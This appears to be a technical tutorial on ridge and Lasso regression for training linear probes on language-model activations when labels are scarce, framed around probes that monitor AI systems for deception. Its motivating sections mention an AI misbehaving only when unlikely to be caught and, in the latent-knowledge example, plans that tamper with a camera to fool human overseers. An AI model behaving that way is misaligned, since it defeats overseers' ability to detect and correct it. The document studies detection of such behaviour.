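# Sparse and Dense Regression for Finding Concepts in Neural Network Activations with Few Labels

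## How is reading a concept from a network a regression problem?

A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that predicts a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. Researchers use probes to find out whether a network represents a concept such as "this statement is false", and if so, at which layer and along which direction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for examining intermediate layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed later probing work on language models, including its weaknesses. More recently, developers have begun to use probes to monitor deployed systems.

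Suppose we have 512 short statements, half true and half false, like those collected in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). One might be "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and another might place a city in a country. We run each statement through a language model and record the model's state at a middle layer, on the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). This state, called the activation, is a vector of 4,096 numbers, a common size for models with seven or eight billion parameters. Stacking the activations gives a table with 512 rows and 4,096 columns, and each row has a label, +1 for true and −1 for false. A linear probe is a list of 4,096 weights, one per column, whose weighted sum should be high for true statements and low for false ones. Finding the weights from the table and its labels is a regression problem with eight times as many unknowns as labels.

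### Why labels run short

A shortage of labels is an artificial problem for statements about cities, since anyone can write ten thousand more. Examples of the concepts that matter for safety are harder to get. A developer who wants a probe for deliberate deception may have thousands of honest transcripts but only one to three verified dishonest ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) gives two reasons to expect so few examples of bad behaviour. Training may have removed most of it, or the model may misbehave only rarely, when it is unlikely to get caught. One of the paper's experiments uses between one and ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. The total number of labels is a poor guide to how much can be learned about spam from such a dataset, because nearly all the examples are ordinary emails.

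Real labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts people most want to monitor, as Checkervarty (2026) points out in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, and people typically train probes on tens to hundreds of examples. Builders of monitors often make up for the shortage by having another language model write labelled conversations. Even larger datasets can have fewer examples than the activations have coordinates. The main probe in *Before the Choice* (2026) had 2,625 training examples for activations with 5,376 coordinates. Those examples came from only 226 families of related cases, so the number of independent examples was even smaller.

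Other labels are missing because nobody can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Plans that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera can also produce good-looking video. The AI has to represent the tampering somehow to predict the doctored video, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training it to report such facts. People can label only the scenes they understand, and on those scenes an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that works out what a human would conclude from the video. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which defines "latent" as hidden from whoever asks the question, proves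 that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest reporter, even if the feedback contains no mistakes. This is one motive for looking inside the network. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) treats ELK as the problem of using labels from easy questions only to find patterns in the activations that track the truth where the output cannot be trusted.

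### The model and its symbols

Write xᵢ for the activation of the i-th example and yᵢ for its label. The standard linear model, in the form that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use, is

yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ, or for all the examples at once, y = Xβ + ε.

Here X is the table of activations, β is the true vector of weights, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The other symbols are:

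- n, the number of labelled examples (512 above), and p, the number of regressors, which are the columns of X (4,096 above).
- δ = n/p, the ratio of samples to dimensions, here 1/8. Hastie and colleagues work with the inverse, γ = p/n, which would be 8.
- k, the number of non-zero entries in β. The ratio k/p is the density of β.
- r² = ‖β‖², the sum of the squared entries of β, which measures the strength of the signal. The signal-to-noise ratio is r²/σ².

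The noise term ε is the part of the label that a weighted sum of the coordinates cannot account for. It includes the effects of wrong labels, facts the network never learned, and any nonlinear dependence of the label on the activation. "Noise" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the activations are recorded without measurement error. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one, and the labels are balanced between +1 and −1, then r² + σ² = 1. For example, a concept whose best linear readout explains 80% of the variation in the labels has r² = 0.8, σ² = 0.2 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.

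Classical statistics holds p fixed and lets n grow, which is of little help when n is 512 and p is 4,096. The theory that fits this case uses the proportional regime, in which n and p grow together while their ratio δ stays fixed.

### Four ways to choose the weights

Least squares picks the vector b that minimises ‖y − Xb‖², the sum of squared errors on the labelled examples. The answer is unique when there are more examples than coordinates and no redundant columns, but not when there are fewer examples than coordinates. In the running example, the vectors that fit all 512 labels exactly normally form a flat set of 3,584 dimensions, and an equally large set would fit shuffled labels. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that b captures the concept, and the prober needs another rule to choose among the candidates.

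Minimum-norm least squares takes the candidate with the smallest ‖b‖². It is a natural default because gradient descent on the squared error converges to it when started from zero with a small enough step. Ridge regression does not require an exact fit and penalises the sum of squared weights. As the penalty strength λ goes to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution. The Lasso instead penalises the sum of absolute weights, ‖b‖₁.

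An example with two coordinates shows how the two penalties differ. Suppose the columns of X are orthogonal and have length one, and least squares gives the weights 3 and 0.5. The last column of the table shows the weights each method gives in this case, with nλ = 1 for ridge and λ = 1 for the Lasso.

| Estimator | What it minimises | Weights in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | ‖y − Xb‖² | (3, 0.5) |
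| Minimum-norm least squares | ‖b‖², among all b that minimise ‖y − Xb‖² | (3, 0.5), since only one b does |
| Ridge | (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖² | (1.5, 0.25) |
| Lasso | ½‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖₁ | (2, 0) |

Ridge divides both weights by two, but dividing by a finite number can't reduce a nonzero weight to zero. The Lasso subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each weight and sets to zero any weight whose size is below that amount. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The LASSO risk for gaussian matrices*, write this operation as the soft-thresholding function η(x; θ), which equals x − θ above θ, x + θ below −θ, and zero in between. This subtraction gives the exact Lasso solution only when the columns are orthogonal, but their theory of the general case uses a version of it.

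When labels are scarce, the penalties also determine which exact fit is chosen. Take a single example with activation (2, 1) and label 2. Any weights with 2b₁ + b₂ = 2 fit it. The minimum-norm fit is (0.8, 0.4), which spreads the weight over both coordinates in proportion to their values. The fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which the Lasso approaches as its penalty vanishes, is (1, 0). One label isn't enough to determine which is right, so the choice depends on a prior guess about β, either that many coordinates each contribute a little or that a few contribute nearly everything.

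### Predicting the label and recovering the direction

A probe can succeed in two senses, and people who train probes do not always say which one they are after.

One aim is to predict labels on new data. The measure for this aim is the excess risk, the expected value of (x₀ᵀβ̂ − x₀ᵀβ)² for a new activation x₀, where β̂ is the fitted vector. This excludes the noise in the new label, which no probe could predict. If the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance one, the excess risk is ‖β̂ − β‖², and a probe that always predicts zero has excess risk r².

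The other aim is to find the direction of β. The cosine of the angle between β̂ and β measures the direction error. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A probe can have a low excess risk or a high cosine with the true β without having both. Suppose two coordinates always take the same value, and β puts all its weight on one of them. A probe that puts all its weight on the other predicts every label as well as β does, but its cosine with β is zero. A probe equal to 2β has a cosine of 1, but if the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance one, its excess risk is r², the same as always answering zero.

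A monitor that flags suspicious transcripts mostly needs accurate predictions. Anyone who wants to intervene on the concept needs its direction. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, edit hidden states to make a model treat false statements as true. The direction also matters for monitors when the data change. If the two coordinates above are no longer correlated in deployment, a probe that relied on the wrong one stops working. ELK requires reliability under this kind of change, from questions people can check to questions they cannot.

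Most experimental papers on probes report the AUROC rather than either of these measures. The AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so β and 2β have the same AUROC. It still measures prediction, so the probe that relied on the duplicate coordinate would not be penalized.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

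The Lasso assumes that few entries of β differ from zero. Interpretability researchers also discuss sparsity, but they often mean something else, so their evidence for sparsity does not necessarily support using the Lasso.

Activations have a sparse code when each one is a combination of a few features from a large set. The usual examples come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained without labels to rewrite activations in this form. The SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim use for the model Gemma-2-9b has 16,384 features, called latents, of which 408 (about 2.5%) are active on an average input.

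A readout is sparse for a particular label when it depends on few regressors, and this is the kind of sparsity the Lasso needs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) enforces it by allowing the probe at most k non-zero coefficients. If some neuron fires only on Python code, the label "this text is Python code" has a readout with k = 1.

In a sparse mapping, the network computes each feature in one layer from only a few features in earlier layers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) train language models in which most weights are zero, so each unit has few inputs by design.

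A concept can depend on many features even when only a few are active on each input. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI whose model of the world records what is at each position in space, while a human thinks in coarser terms such as "inside the vault". Suppose there are 10,000 positions, 4,000 of them inside the vault, and one feature per position that equals 1 when the diamond is there and 0 otherwise. Exactly one feature is active in any scene, but the label "the diamond is in the vault" is the sum of 4,000 features, so k is 4,000 and the density k/p is 0.4.

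β can also be sparse when X is dense. In Bayati and Montanari's theory, every entry of X comes from a Gaussian distribution, so every coordinate is non-zero on every example, but all but a few entries of β can still be zero.

The human's concept also doesn't have to stay spread out. If a later layer of the same AI computed "diamond in the vault" as a single feature, k would be 1 for a probe at that layer. The 4,000 connections would then be in the mapping between the two layers. So k depends on the label, the layer and the choice of coordinates, and we can't say whether a concept is sparse until all three are fixed.

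### What the regression model takes for granted

The model above is simple enough to analyze exactly, but only because it rests on many assumptions about networks and labels. There is good reason to doubt five of them.

- The label is a linear function of the activation, plus noise. Probers have their own reasons for staying linear: *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes the worry that a larger probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer off the network, and that it needs more labels. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), linear classifiers separated true from false statements better than a small neural network did. That is mildly encouraging, although a flexible probe can also lose simply because it overfits.
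- The regressors are independent and Gaussian. Bayati and Montanari's proof needs this, though their simulations on gene-expression data and hospital records suggest that the formulas hold more widely. Hastie and colleagues allow correlated coordinates for least squares and ridge. Activations from 512 statements written to a few templates are a long way from independent Gaussian numbers.
- The labels are continuous. Real ones mostly take two values, and practitioners usually fit logistic regression, which models the probability of each value. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) does so on centred activations from the final token, with a weight decay that plays much the same part as ridge's penalty.
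- Someone knows the coordinates in which β is sparse. Ridge does not care, because rotating the axes leaves the sum of squares alone. The Lasso does: the weights (1, 0) become roughly (0.71, 0.71) after a turn of 45 degrees, k goes from 1 to 2, and the penalty rises by 41%. Gurnee and colleagues see some reason to expect individual neurons to carry meaning, but none for the axes of the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs from which most probes of truth read.
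- The labels mean what the prober thinks they mean. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a dataset that sets politicians' names against random tokens, which cannot separate "is a politician" from "is a person". The same trouble affects probes for honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes that differ mainly in their training data, and finds that some probes presented as deception detectors had in effect learned from labels for lying. A truth probe fitted only where the model answers truthfully has labels that fit both the correct answer and whatever the model is about to say, a problem that *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) takes up. AISI's *Interpretability* agenda, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a close relative among its open problems: whether probes that seem to find a model's beliefs have instead found what the model takes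 its user to believe.

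## How much can dense regression learn with fewer labels than dimensions?

Least squares and ridge suit a concept that depends on many coordinates. If the coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, we can calculate exactly how well both methods do when n and p are large. Real activations look quite different, but the calculation is a useful baseline. It also helps show what real activations must be like if a few hundred labels are enough for a good probe.

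### Independent coordinates

With more labels than coordinates, so that δ is above 1, the excess risk of least squares approaches

σ²/(δ − 1).

The signal strength r² is absent because least squares gets β right on average, and its only error comes from fitting the noise in the labels. With fewer labels than coordinates, the excess risk of minimum-norm least squares approaches

r²(1 − δ) + σ²δ/(1 − δ).

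Hastie and colleagues give both limits. The first term is the part of β that the data don't determine. In the running example, 512 activations span a 512-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, and the minimum-norm fit has no component outside it. A random subspace of that size contains, on average, a share δ of β's squared length. The fit misses the remaining 1 − δ even if every label is perfect. The second term is again fitted noise.

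Both noise terms grow without limit as δ approaches 1. When n equals p, there is only one exact fit, so the minimum-norm rule cannot select one with smaller weights. Some weighted combinations of the activations almost cancel out while the noise in their labels does not, so the fit needs very large weights to reproduce that noise. The noise averages out when there are many more labels than dimensions, and when there are many fewer, the minimum-norm rule can select a fit with small weights from the many exact ones.

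The table uses p = 4,096, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. These values describe the concept whose best linear readout explains 80% of the variation in the labels, rescaled so that a probe that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1.

| Labels n | δ | Least squares (minimum-norm if δ < 1) | Tuned ridge | Cosine of ridge weights with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.125 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
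| 2,048 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 10.4 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 40,960 | 10 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.99 |

Between 3,072 and 5,120 labels, least squares is worse than always predicting zero. Without a penalty, fitting 2,000 labels works better than fitting 4,000. If the noise is as strong as the signal, the minimum-norm fit is worse than predicting zero at every δ below 1.

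Ridge removes the peak. In this model the best penalty is λ = σ²/(δr²), which is 2 for the example with 512 labels. A prober doesn't know σ² or r², but leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each example on a probe fitted to all the others, leads to the same risk in the limit. The excess risk E of tuned ridge is the positive root of

E² + E(δr² + σ² − r²) − r²σ² = 0.

The equation is easier to interpret in the form E = r²(σ² + E)/(δr² + σ² + E). When ridge estimates one weight, the errors in all the other weights act as extra noise, so the total noise is σ² + E. The right-hand side is the error that remains after the best possible shrinkage against that much noise. E appears on both sides because the error in each weight makes the others harder to estimate.

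For 512 labels the equation becomes E² − 0.625E − 0.25 = 0, whose positive root is 0.902. The ridge formula in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015), which covers any covariance, gives the same number. So the tuned probe removes only about a tenth of the error of a probe that has learned nothing, and it improves on the minimum-norm fit by less than 0.01. Its cosine with the true direction is √(1 − E/r²), or 0.31. The penalty hardly affects the cosine here, which is also 0.31 with no penalty and 0.30 as the penalty goes to infinity.

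It is hard to do much better without more labels. Noiseless labels would lower the excess risk only to 0.875. Dropping half the coordinates at random would double δ but also discard half the signal, raising the risk to 0.95. If the concept is dense, with independent Gaussian weights in β, tuned ridge is the Bayes estimator, so no other method has a lower expected squared error.

None of these formulas contains k, the number of non-zero weights, because rotating the axes changes neither the ridge penalty nor the distribution of independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Ridge therefore has the same risk on a concept that lies on one coordinate as on that concept rotated to spread over all 4,096. The Lasso's risk on the same example falls steeply as k gets small.

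### When some directions vary more than others

Probes often have an excess risk far below 0.90, a level that would make most of them useless. One likely reason is that activations vary far more in some directions than in others.

Write s₁, s₂, …, sₚ for the variances of the activations along their principal directions, which are the uncorrelated axes of the cloud of activations. From the formula of Hastie and colleagues for correlated coordinates, one can work out that the minimum-norm fit recovers on average a share sⱼ/(sⱼ + t) of β's component along direction j. The threshold t is the number that solves

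Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + t) = n.

The fractions of the components that the fit recovers therefore add up to n, and they are larger for directions with higher variance. If all 4,096 directions have variance one, then t is 7 and the fit recovers an eighth of every component. If the variances are unequal, the fit recovers most of each component with variance well above t and very little of each component with variance well below it. The sum on the left is the effective dimension at threshold t. A ridge penalty raises t, which lowers the effective dimension below n.

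Suppose that 64 of the 4,096 directions have variance 50 and the others have variance one, so that the 64 carry 44% of the total variance. Suppose also that the concept lies within the 64, with the same signal and noise in the labels as before. With 512 labels, t is about 7.8. The fit recovers 86% of each component of the concept, and the minimum-norm probe's excess risk is 0.08 instead of 0.91. Ordinary least squares on the 64 directions alone, with a δ of 8, would have an excess risk of 0.04, so the minimum-norm probe gets most of the benefit of knowing the right directions without needing them to be identified in advance.

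But if the concept lies in the other 4,032 directions, the same calculation gives an excess risk of 1.04, which is worse than answering zero. The activations are the same in both cases, so we can't use a plot of their variances to work out how many labels a concept needs unless we also know which directions the concept uses.

Experiments on image classifiers supported this picture. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) ran ridge regression on features from residual networks and tried to predict the test error from the training data alone. Bounds based on the size of the weights failed because the weights grew with the dataset while the test error fell. Generalised cross-validation, a formula from the 1970s that multiplies the training error by a correction computed from the observed variances, was accurate over a wide range of dataset sizes and penalties. Pretrained networks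 gave better features than random ones, even though the variances of those features decayed less favourably, because the labels lined up better with the high-variance directions.

This is indirect evidence for probes on language models, because the features in those experiments were mostly gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. There are far more of these gradients than activations in a layer. The effective dimension is also hard to measure in practice, because the variances observed in the sample can be far from the true ones when n is much smaller than p. Wei and colleagues saw this in their data, where extrapolating from the observed decay would have misled them.

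The benefit of unequal variances can be large enough that extra coordinates help. Hastie and colleagues study a model in which the labels depend on a few hidden variables plus noise, and every observed coordinate is a noisy mixture of those variables. In simulations with 20 hidden variables, the risk of the minimum-norm fit kept falling as p grew past n, because each new coordinate was another measurement of the same 20 quantities. With p far above n, the best ridge penalty was zero, because the noise in the coordinates already acted as a penalty.

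Whether a concept in a language model lies in high-variance directions depends partly on the dataset. A ±1 feature has variance 1 if it is positive in half the examples, but only 0.004 if it is positive in one example out of a thousand. In a collection of short statements, half true and half false, truth is one of the few things that vary, so a truth probe is likely to be easier to learn there than a deception probe is on ordinary traffic. Preprocessing also matters. A few coordinates of language-model activations can be enormous (these are called "massive activations"), and rescaling every coordinate to unit variance changes which directions have the highest variance.

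Correlated coordinates are less helpful for estimating β itself. Dobriban and Wager prove an "inaccuracy principle" for tuned ridge, that a covariance which makes prediction easier also makes β harder to estimate. It holds when the weights in β are random and unrelated to the covariance. With a δ of 1/8, their identity implies that the squared error in β is at least 7/8 of r², whatever the covariance. The error can be smaller if the concept lines up with the high-variance directions, but then the prober is relying on that alignment.

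### Labels with two values

If the activations form a single Gaussian cloud, a linear readout can explain at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variation in a yes-or-no label coded as ±1. The 80% in the running example is therefore impossible for such labels. The readout reaches 64% only when the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. Even then, tuned ridge with 512 labels and 4,096 independent coordinates would classify only 59% of new examples correctly. With 4,096 labels, it would classify 74% correctly.

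A readout that explains 80% needs something like two clouds, one for each class. Suppose each cloud has variance one in every direction and their centres are 4 units apart. The best possible classifier is then right 97.7% of the time. A prober with 256 examples of each class could simply subtract one class mean from the other and use the difference as the weights. For this case, the classification formula of Dobriban and Wager reduces to an accuracy of

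Φ(α²/√(α² + 1/δ)),

where α is half the distance between the centres and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With α = 2 and δ = 1/8 this gives 88%, and the cosine with the true direction is 0.58. The gap between the clouds makes the concept's own direction a high-variance one, with variance 5 against 1 for the rest, so this is another case of the effect in the previous subsection.

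Logistic regression fits a probe to such labels by minimising the average of log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + c))) over the examples, where w is the weight vector and c an intercept. When there are fewer labels than dimensions, some plane almost always separates the two classes perfectly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimise it. Adding a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss makes the solution finite.

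The difference of class means is the limit of this probe under a heavy penalty. When λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero, where the loss is nearly a straight line in w. Its steepest downward slope points from the mean of the negative examples to the mean of the positive ones. The solution is approximately

w ≈ π(1 − π)(m₊ − m₋)/λ,

where m₊ and m₋ are the two class means and π is the share of positive examples. As λ grows, w shrinks towards zero but its direction settles on m₊ − m₋. So a difference-of-means probe and a lightly penalised logistic probe are two ends of one family, and λ selects a point between them.

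The best penalty depends on the data. For two equally common Gaussian clouds, it is infinite, according to earlier work that *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) aims to extend. For clouds of unequal frequency, such as rare spam among ordinary emails, it is finite. The difference of means also ignores correlations between coordinates, which can reduce accuracy when the clouds are stretched.

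How much accuracy dense regression loses when labels are scarce depends on all the variances. Dobriban and Wager compare two covariances with a similar ratio of largest to smallest variance, placing the classes so that the best possible error is 1% for both. Regularised discriminant analysis, which like ridge can be tuned from a full correction for correlations to the plain difference of means, did far worse on one than on the other. Ridge regression with continuous labels performed about equally well on both, so results for continuous labels don't automatically carry over to classification.

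### Ridge logistic probes on language models

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses ridge logistic probes in a Gaussian model and tests them on language models. In the Gaussian model, activations have independent Gaussian coordinates, and the probability of a positive label is a logistic function of a weighted sum of those coordinates. The fitted weight vector is split into a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length h perpendicular to it. As n and p grow with their ratio fixed, a and h converge to values that solve three equations in δ, λ and the signal strength. The proof replaces the large random matrix of activations with two random vectors, which reduces a problem with thousands of unknown weights to one with a few unknown numbers.

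The probe's accuracy then depends only on a/h and on how predictable the labels are. Its cosine with the true direction is a/√(a² + h²). Two probes trained on separate samples share the aligned part but have unrelated errors, so the cosine between them is roughly a²/(a² + h²), the square of each probe's cosine with the true direction. In the earlier example, where that cosine was 0.31, two probes trained on separate sets of 512 labels would have a cosine of about 0.10 with each other.

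The experiments cover six instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and six datasets: film-review sentiment, statements about cities, common claims, counterfactual facts, hate speech and sarcasm. RAPTOR standardises each coordinate, tries 100 penalties, keeps the one with the best validation accuracy and refits. Gao and colleagues compare it with the same probe at a fixed light penalty, the difference of class means, GCS, which models a concept as a distribution over directions, and the nonlinear method xRFM. The table gives averages over all 36 combinations of model and dataset. Stability is the average cosine between directions after dropping a random 20% of the training data, for 18 of the combinations.

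| Method | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy averaged over layers | Stability (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge logistic, tuned (RAPTOR) | 86.6% | 81.9% | 0.90 |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 81.9% | 0.70 |
| GCS | 84.9% | 78.5% | 0.95 |
| Ridge logistic, fixed light penalty | 83.6% | 78.3% | 0.81 |
| Difference of class means | 82.7% | 74.7% | 0.99 |

Tuning one number instead of leaving it fixed raises accuracy by about three points, and a tuned linear probe is about as accurate as the nonlinear method. RAPTOR's small lead over xRFM is weak evidence that it is better. On the counterfactual facts, RAPTOR led by 1.9 points when examples about the same subject could appear in both training and test data, and by 0.01 points when they could not.

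The results on individual datasets fit the theory better than the averages do. In the Gaussian model, the best penalty rises with the noise in the labels. On common claims, where no method got above 76%, the difference of means beat the light penalty for all six models. On sarcasm, the light penalty reached 88% to 96% and beat the difference of means for all six, usually by four to six points. We'd expect this if the common-claims labels are noisy and the sarcasm labels are clean. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the difference of means used raw coordinates and the logistic probes used standardised ones.

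The stability column is a poor guide to whether a direction is correct. The difference of means was the most stable method and also the least accurate. Two runs that each drop 20% of the examples still share most of their data, so their errors are similar. The cosine between their directions can therefore be close to 1 even if both directions are far from the correct one.

On the statements about cities, every method reached at least 97% accuracy at its best layer. Under the single-cloud model with independent coordinates, a tuned ridge probe would reach only 74% with as many labels as dimensions. The city activations must therefore be much easier to classify than data from that model, presumably because truth is a high-variance direction in such a narrow dataset.

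### How far does the Gaussian theory carry over?

Universality theorems show that a result for Gaussian data also holds for other kinds of data. Oymak and Tropp (2015), in *Universality Laws for Randomized Dimension Reduction, with Applications*, prove such theorems for random matrices whose entries are independent and symmetric around zero, with variance one, even if most entries are zero. They apply these theorems to the prediction error of the Lasso, but also show that some related quantities depend on the distribution of the entries.

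Hastie and colleagues also study a case closer to neural networks, in which Gaussian inputs pass through one layer of random weights and a suitable nonlinear function. The resulting coordinates are not independent, but the minimum-norm fit has the same limiting risk as it would if they were. More generally, they hypothesize that ridge regression has the same risk on network features as on Gaussian data with the same covariance, though they don't expect this to hold for every network or input distribution.

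These theorems give good reason not to worry about whether individual coordinates have a bell-shaped distribution. They don't justify treating a trained model's activations as independent coordinates, because their hypothesis keeps the covariance, which can change the excess risk from 0.91 to 0.08. They also don't cover examples that depend on one another, such as templated statements.

Gaussian formulas need extra care in classification, and *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) is about their failures there. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* compared Gaussian clouds with clouds that produce more extreme values, and found that the Gaussian ones had the lowest test error at any given ratio of samples to dimensions. Gaussian formulas could therefore predict too low a test error for activations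 with heavy tails.

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test of the Gaussian formula on language models. In each of 12 settings (two models, three datasets and two layers), they trained probes on six different fractions of the data and compared held-out accuracy with the formula's prediction. The median rank correlation between the two across settings was 0.86, with a range from 0.60 to 1.00.

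This support is weaker than it sounds because Gao and colleagues chose the ridge penalty in each setting to maximise the correlation they report, with chosen values ranging from 1/3 to 100,000. The prediction also uses the aligned and orthogonal parts estimated from each probe's actual scores, rather than starting from δ, λ and the signal strength. The test therefore mostly checks whether the last step, from scores to accuracy, works on real activations. It doesn't show whether the theory can predict in advance how many labels a probe needs.

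The test also can't show that accuracy depends on the ratio n/p rather than on n alone. The dimension p was fixed within each setting, so n and δ rose together, and any prediction that increases with n would have a high rank correlation with accuracy if accuracy also increases with n. Separating the two would require changing p as well, for instance by projecting the activations onto fewer random directions and checking whether accuracy stays the same when n shrinks in proportion.

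## How much does the Lasso gain when few coefficients matter?

With 512 labels and 4,096 independent coordinates, tuned ridge has an excess risk of 0.90, no matter how many coordinates the concept depends on. If the concept depends on only ten, the Lasso's excess risk is about 0.05. The theory behind the Lasso figure reduces a regression with thousands of unknown weights to estimating one number from one noisy measurement.

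### Soft thresholding a single coefficient

Suppose we measure a coefficient βⱼ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, and then soft-threshold the measurement at αs, which shrinks it by αs or sets it to zero. If βⱼ is zero, the expected squared error falls from s² to

2s²[(1 + α²)Φ(−α) − αφ(α)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and φ is its density. If βⱼ is far above the threshold, the expected squared error rises from s² to s²(1 + α²), because the shrinkage adds a bias of αs to the noise. At α = 2.4, for example, the error is 0.0033s² for a zero coefficient and 6.8s² for a large one.

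Thresholding reduces the total error when zeros greatly outnumber large coefficients. With 10 large coefficients among 4,096, the unthresholded measurements have a total squared error of 4,096s². Thresholding at 2.4s reduces this to about 81s², of which the ten large coefficients contribute 68s². Ridge shrinks every measurement by the same factor, so it can't remove most of the noise from the zeros without also shrinking the large coefficients close to zero.

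### The noise depends on the error

In a regression, nobody measures βⱼ directly. But a prober could multiply each label by the j-th coordinate of its activation and average over the n examples. If the coordinates are independent with variance one, the result is βⱼ plus noise, which comes partly from the labels and partly from all the other coordinates. Suppose the prober already has estimates of the other weights and subtracts their contributions first. Only the errors in those estimates then add to the label noise, and the variance of the measurement is about

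s² = (σ² + E)/n,

where E is the excess risk. (The ridge formula had the same feedback.) The excess risk is in turn the sum of the errors that remain after soft thresholding:

E = Σⱼ 𝔼[(η(βⱼ + sZ; αs) − βⱼ)²],

where η is the soft-thresholding function and Z is a standard normal variable.

Bayati and Montanari proved that the solution of these two equations gives the Lasso's excess risk in the proportional regime. The solution also gives the joint distribution of fitted and true weights across coordinates, which is the same as if each fitted weight came from measuring the true weight with noise s and soft-thresholding the result. The penalty λ determines α through λ = nαs(1 − m/n), where m is the number of non-zero fitted weights.

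We can solve the equations iteratively. In the running example, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and we assume the concept depends on ten equal coefficients of about 0.32 each.

1. Start with every weight at zero. The excess risk is 1, so s² = 1.25/512 and s is 0.049. The coefficients are more than six times as large as the noise.
2. Soft-threshold at 2.4s. The excess risk falls to 0.20.
3. The smaller error reduces the noise to s = 0.030. Thresholding again, at 2.4 times the new s, gives an excess risk of 0.07.
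4. Further rounds give 0.051 and 0.048, and the values settle at an excess risk of 0.047 and s = 0.024.

The proof works in much the same way. It uses approximate message passing (AMP), an algorithm that repeatedly soft-thresholds its current estimates and corrects the residuals by an amount that depends on how many weights were nonzero after the previous round. Bayati and Montanari use these equations to track AMP's error from round to round, then prove that AMP converges to the Lasso solution.

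The theorem is about infinitely large problems, but their simulations agreed well with it at a few hundred variables. The hospital records they used have 0–1 features, and only 3.1% of the entries are non-zero. These records resemble the latents of a sparse autoencoder more than Gaussian data does, so the agreement on them is encouraging. But they generated the true coefficients and the noise themselves, so the simulations don't test whether real labels have sparse readouts. *LASSO risk and phase transition under dependence* (2021) derives a corresponding formula for correlated Gaussian coordinates.

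### Choosing the penalty from the data

The best α depends on k and on the size of the coefficients, which a prober doesn't know. Bayati and Montanari's theorem covers one fixed penalty at a time, so it doesn't strictly apply to a penalty chosen from the data. *The distribution of the Lasso* (Miolane and Montanari, 2018) proves that the predictions hold for a range of penalties at once, so they also apply to a penalty chosen from the data within that range. It also shows that cross-validation with many folds comes close to the best penalty in the range.

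Their results include a way to estimate the error on new labels without held-out data:

σ² + E ≈ (mean squared training error)/(1 − m/n)².

The denominator corrects for overfitting. A fit with 256 non-zero weights on 512 labels has a test error about four times its training error.

In their simulations with 8,000 coordinates, a tenth of them relevant, penalties chosen from the data gave a half to a third of the squared error of a standard theoretical choice, σ√(2 log p), over a broad range of sample sizes. The theoretical penalty is large enough to exclude nearly all irrelevant coordinates, which is stricter than prediction requires.

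Guarantees that assume less about the data tend to be much weaker. *Prediction Error of Cross-Validated Lasso* (Chatterjee and Jafarov, 2015) bounds the error of a cross-validated Lasso on the training inputs with essentially no condition on X. In the ten-coefficient example, the bound is more than 200, while always predicting zero has an error of about 1. The bound shows that the error goes to zero as the number of labels grows, but it is too loose to show whether 512 labels are enough.

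### When the Lasso breaks down

If every non-zero coefficient is far above the threshold, their exact sizes drop out of the equations. Write ε for the density k/p (a number here, unrelated to the noise vector). The average squared error per coordinate is then s² times

M = min over α of { ε(1 + α²) + 2(1 − ε)[(1 + α²)Φ(−α) − αφ(α)] }.

The total error is E = ps²M. Substituting s² = (σ² + E)/n gives E = (σ² + E)M/δ, and solving for E gives

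E = σ²M/(δ − M).

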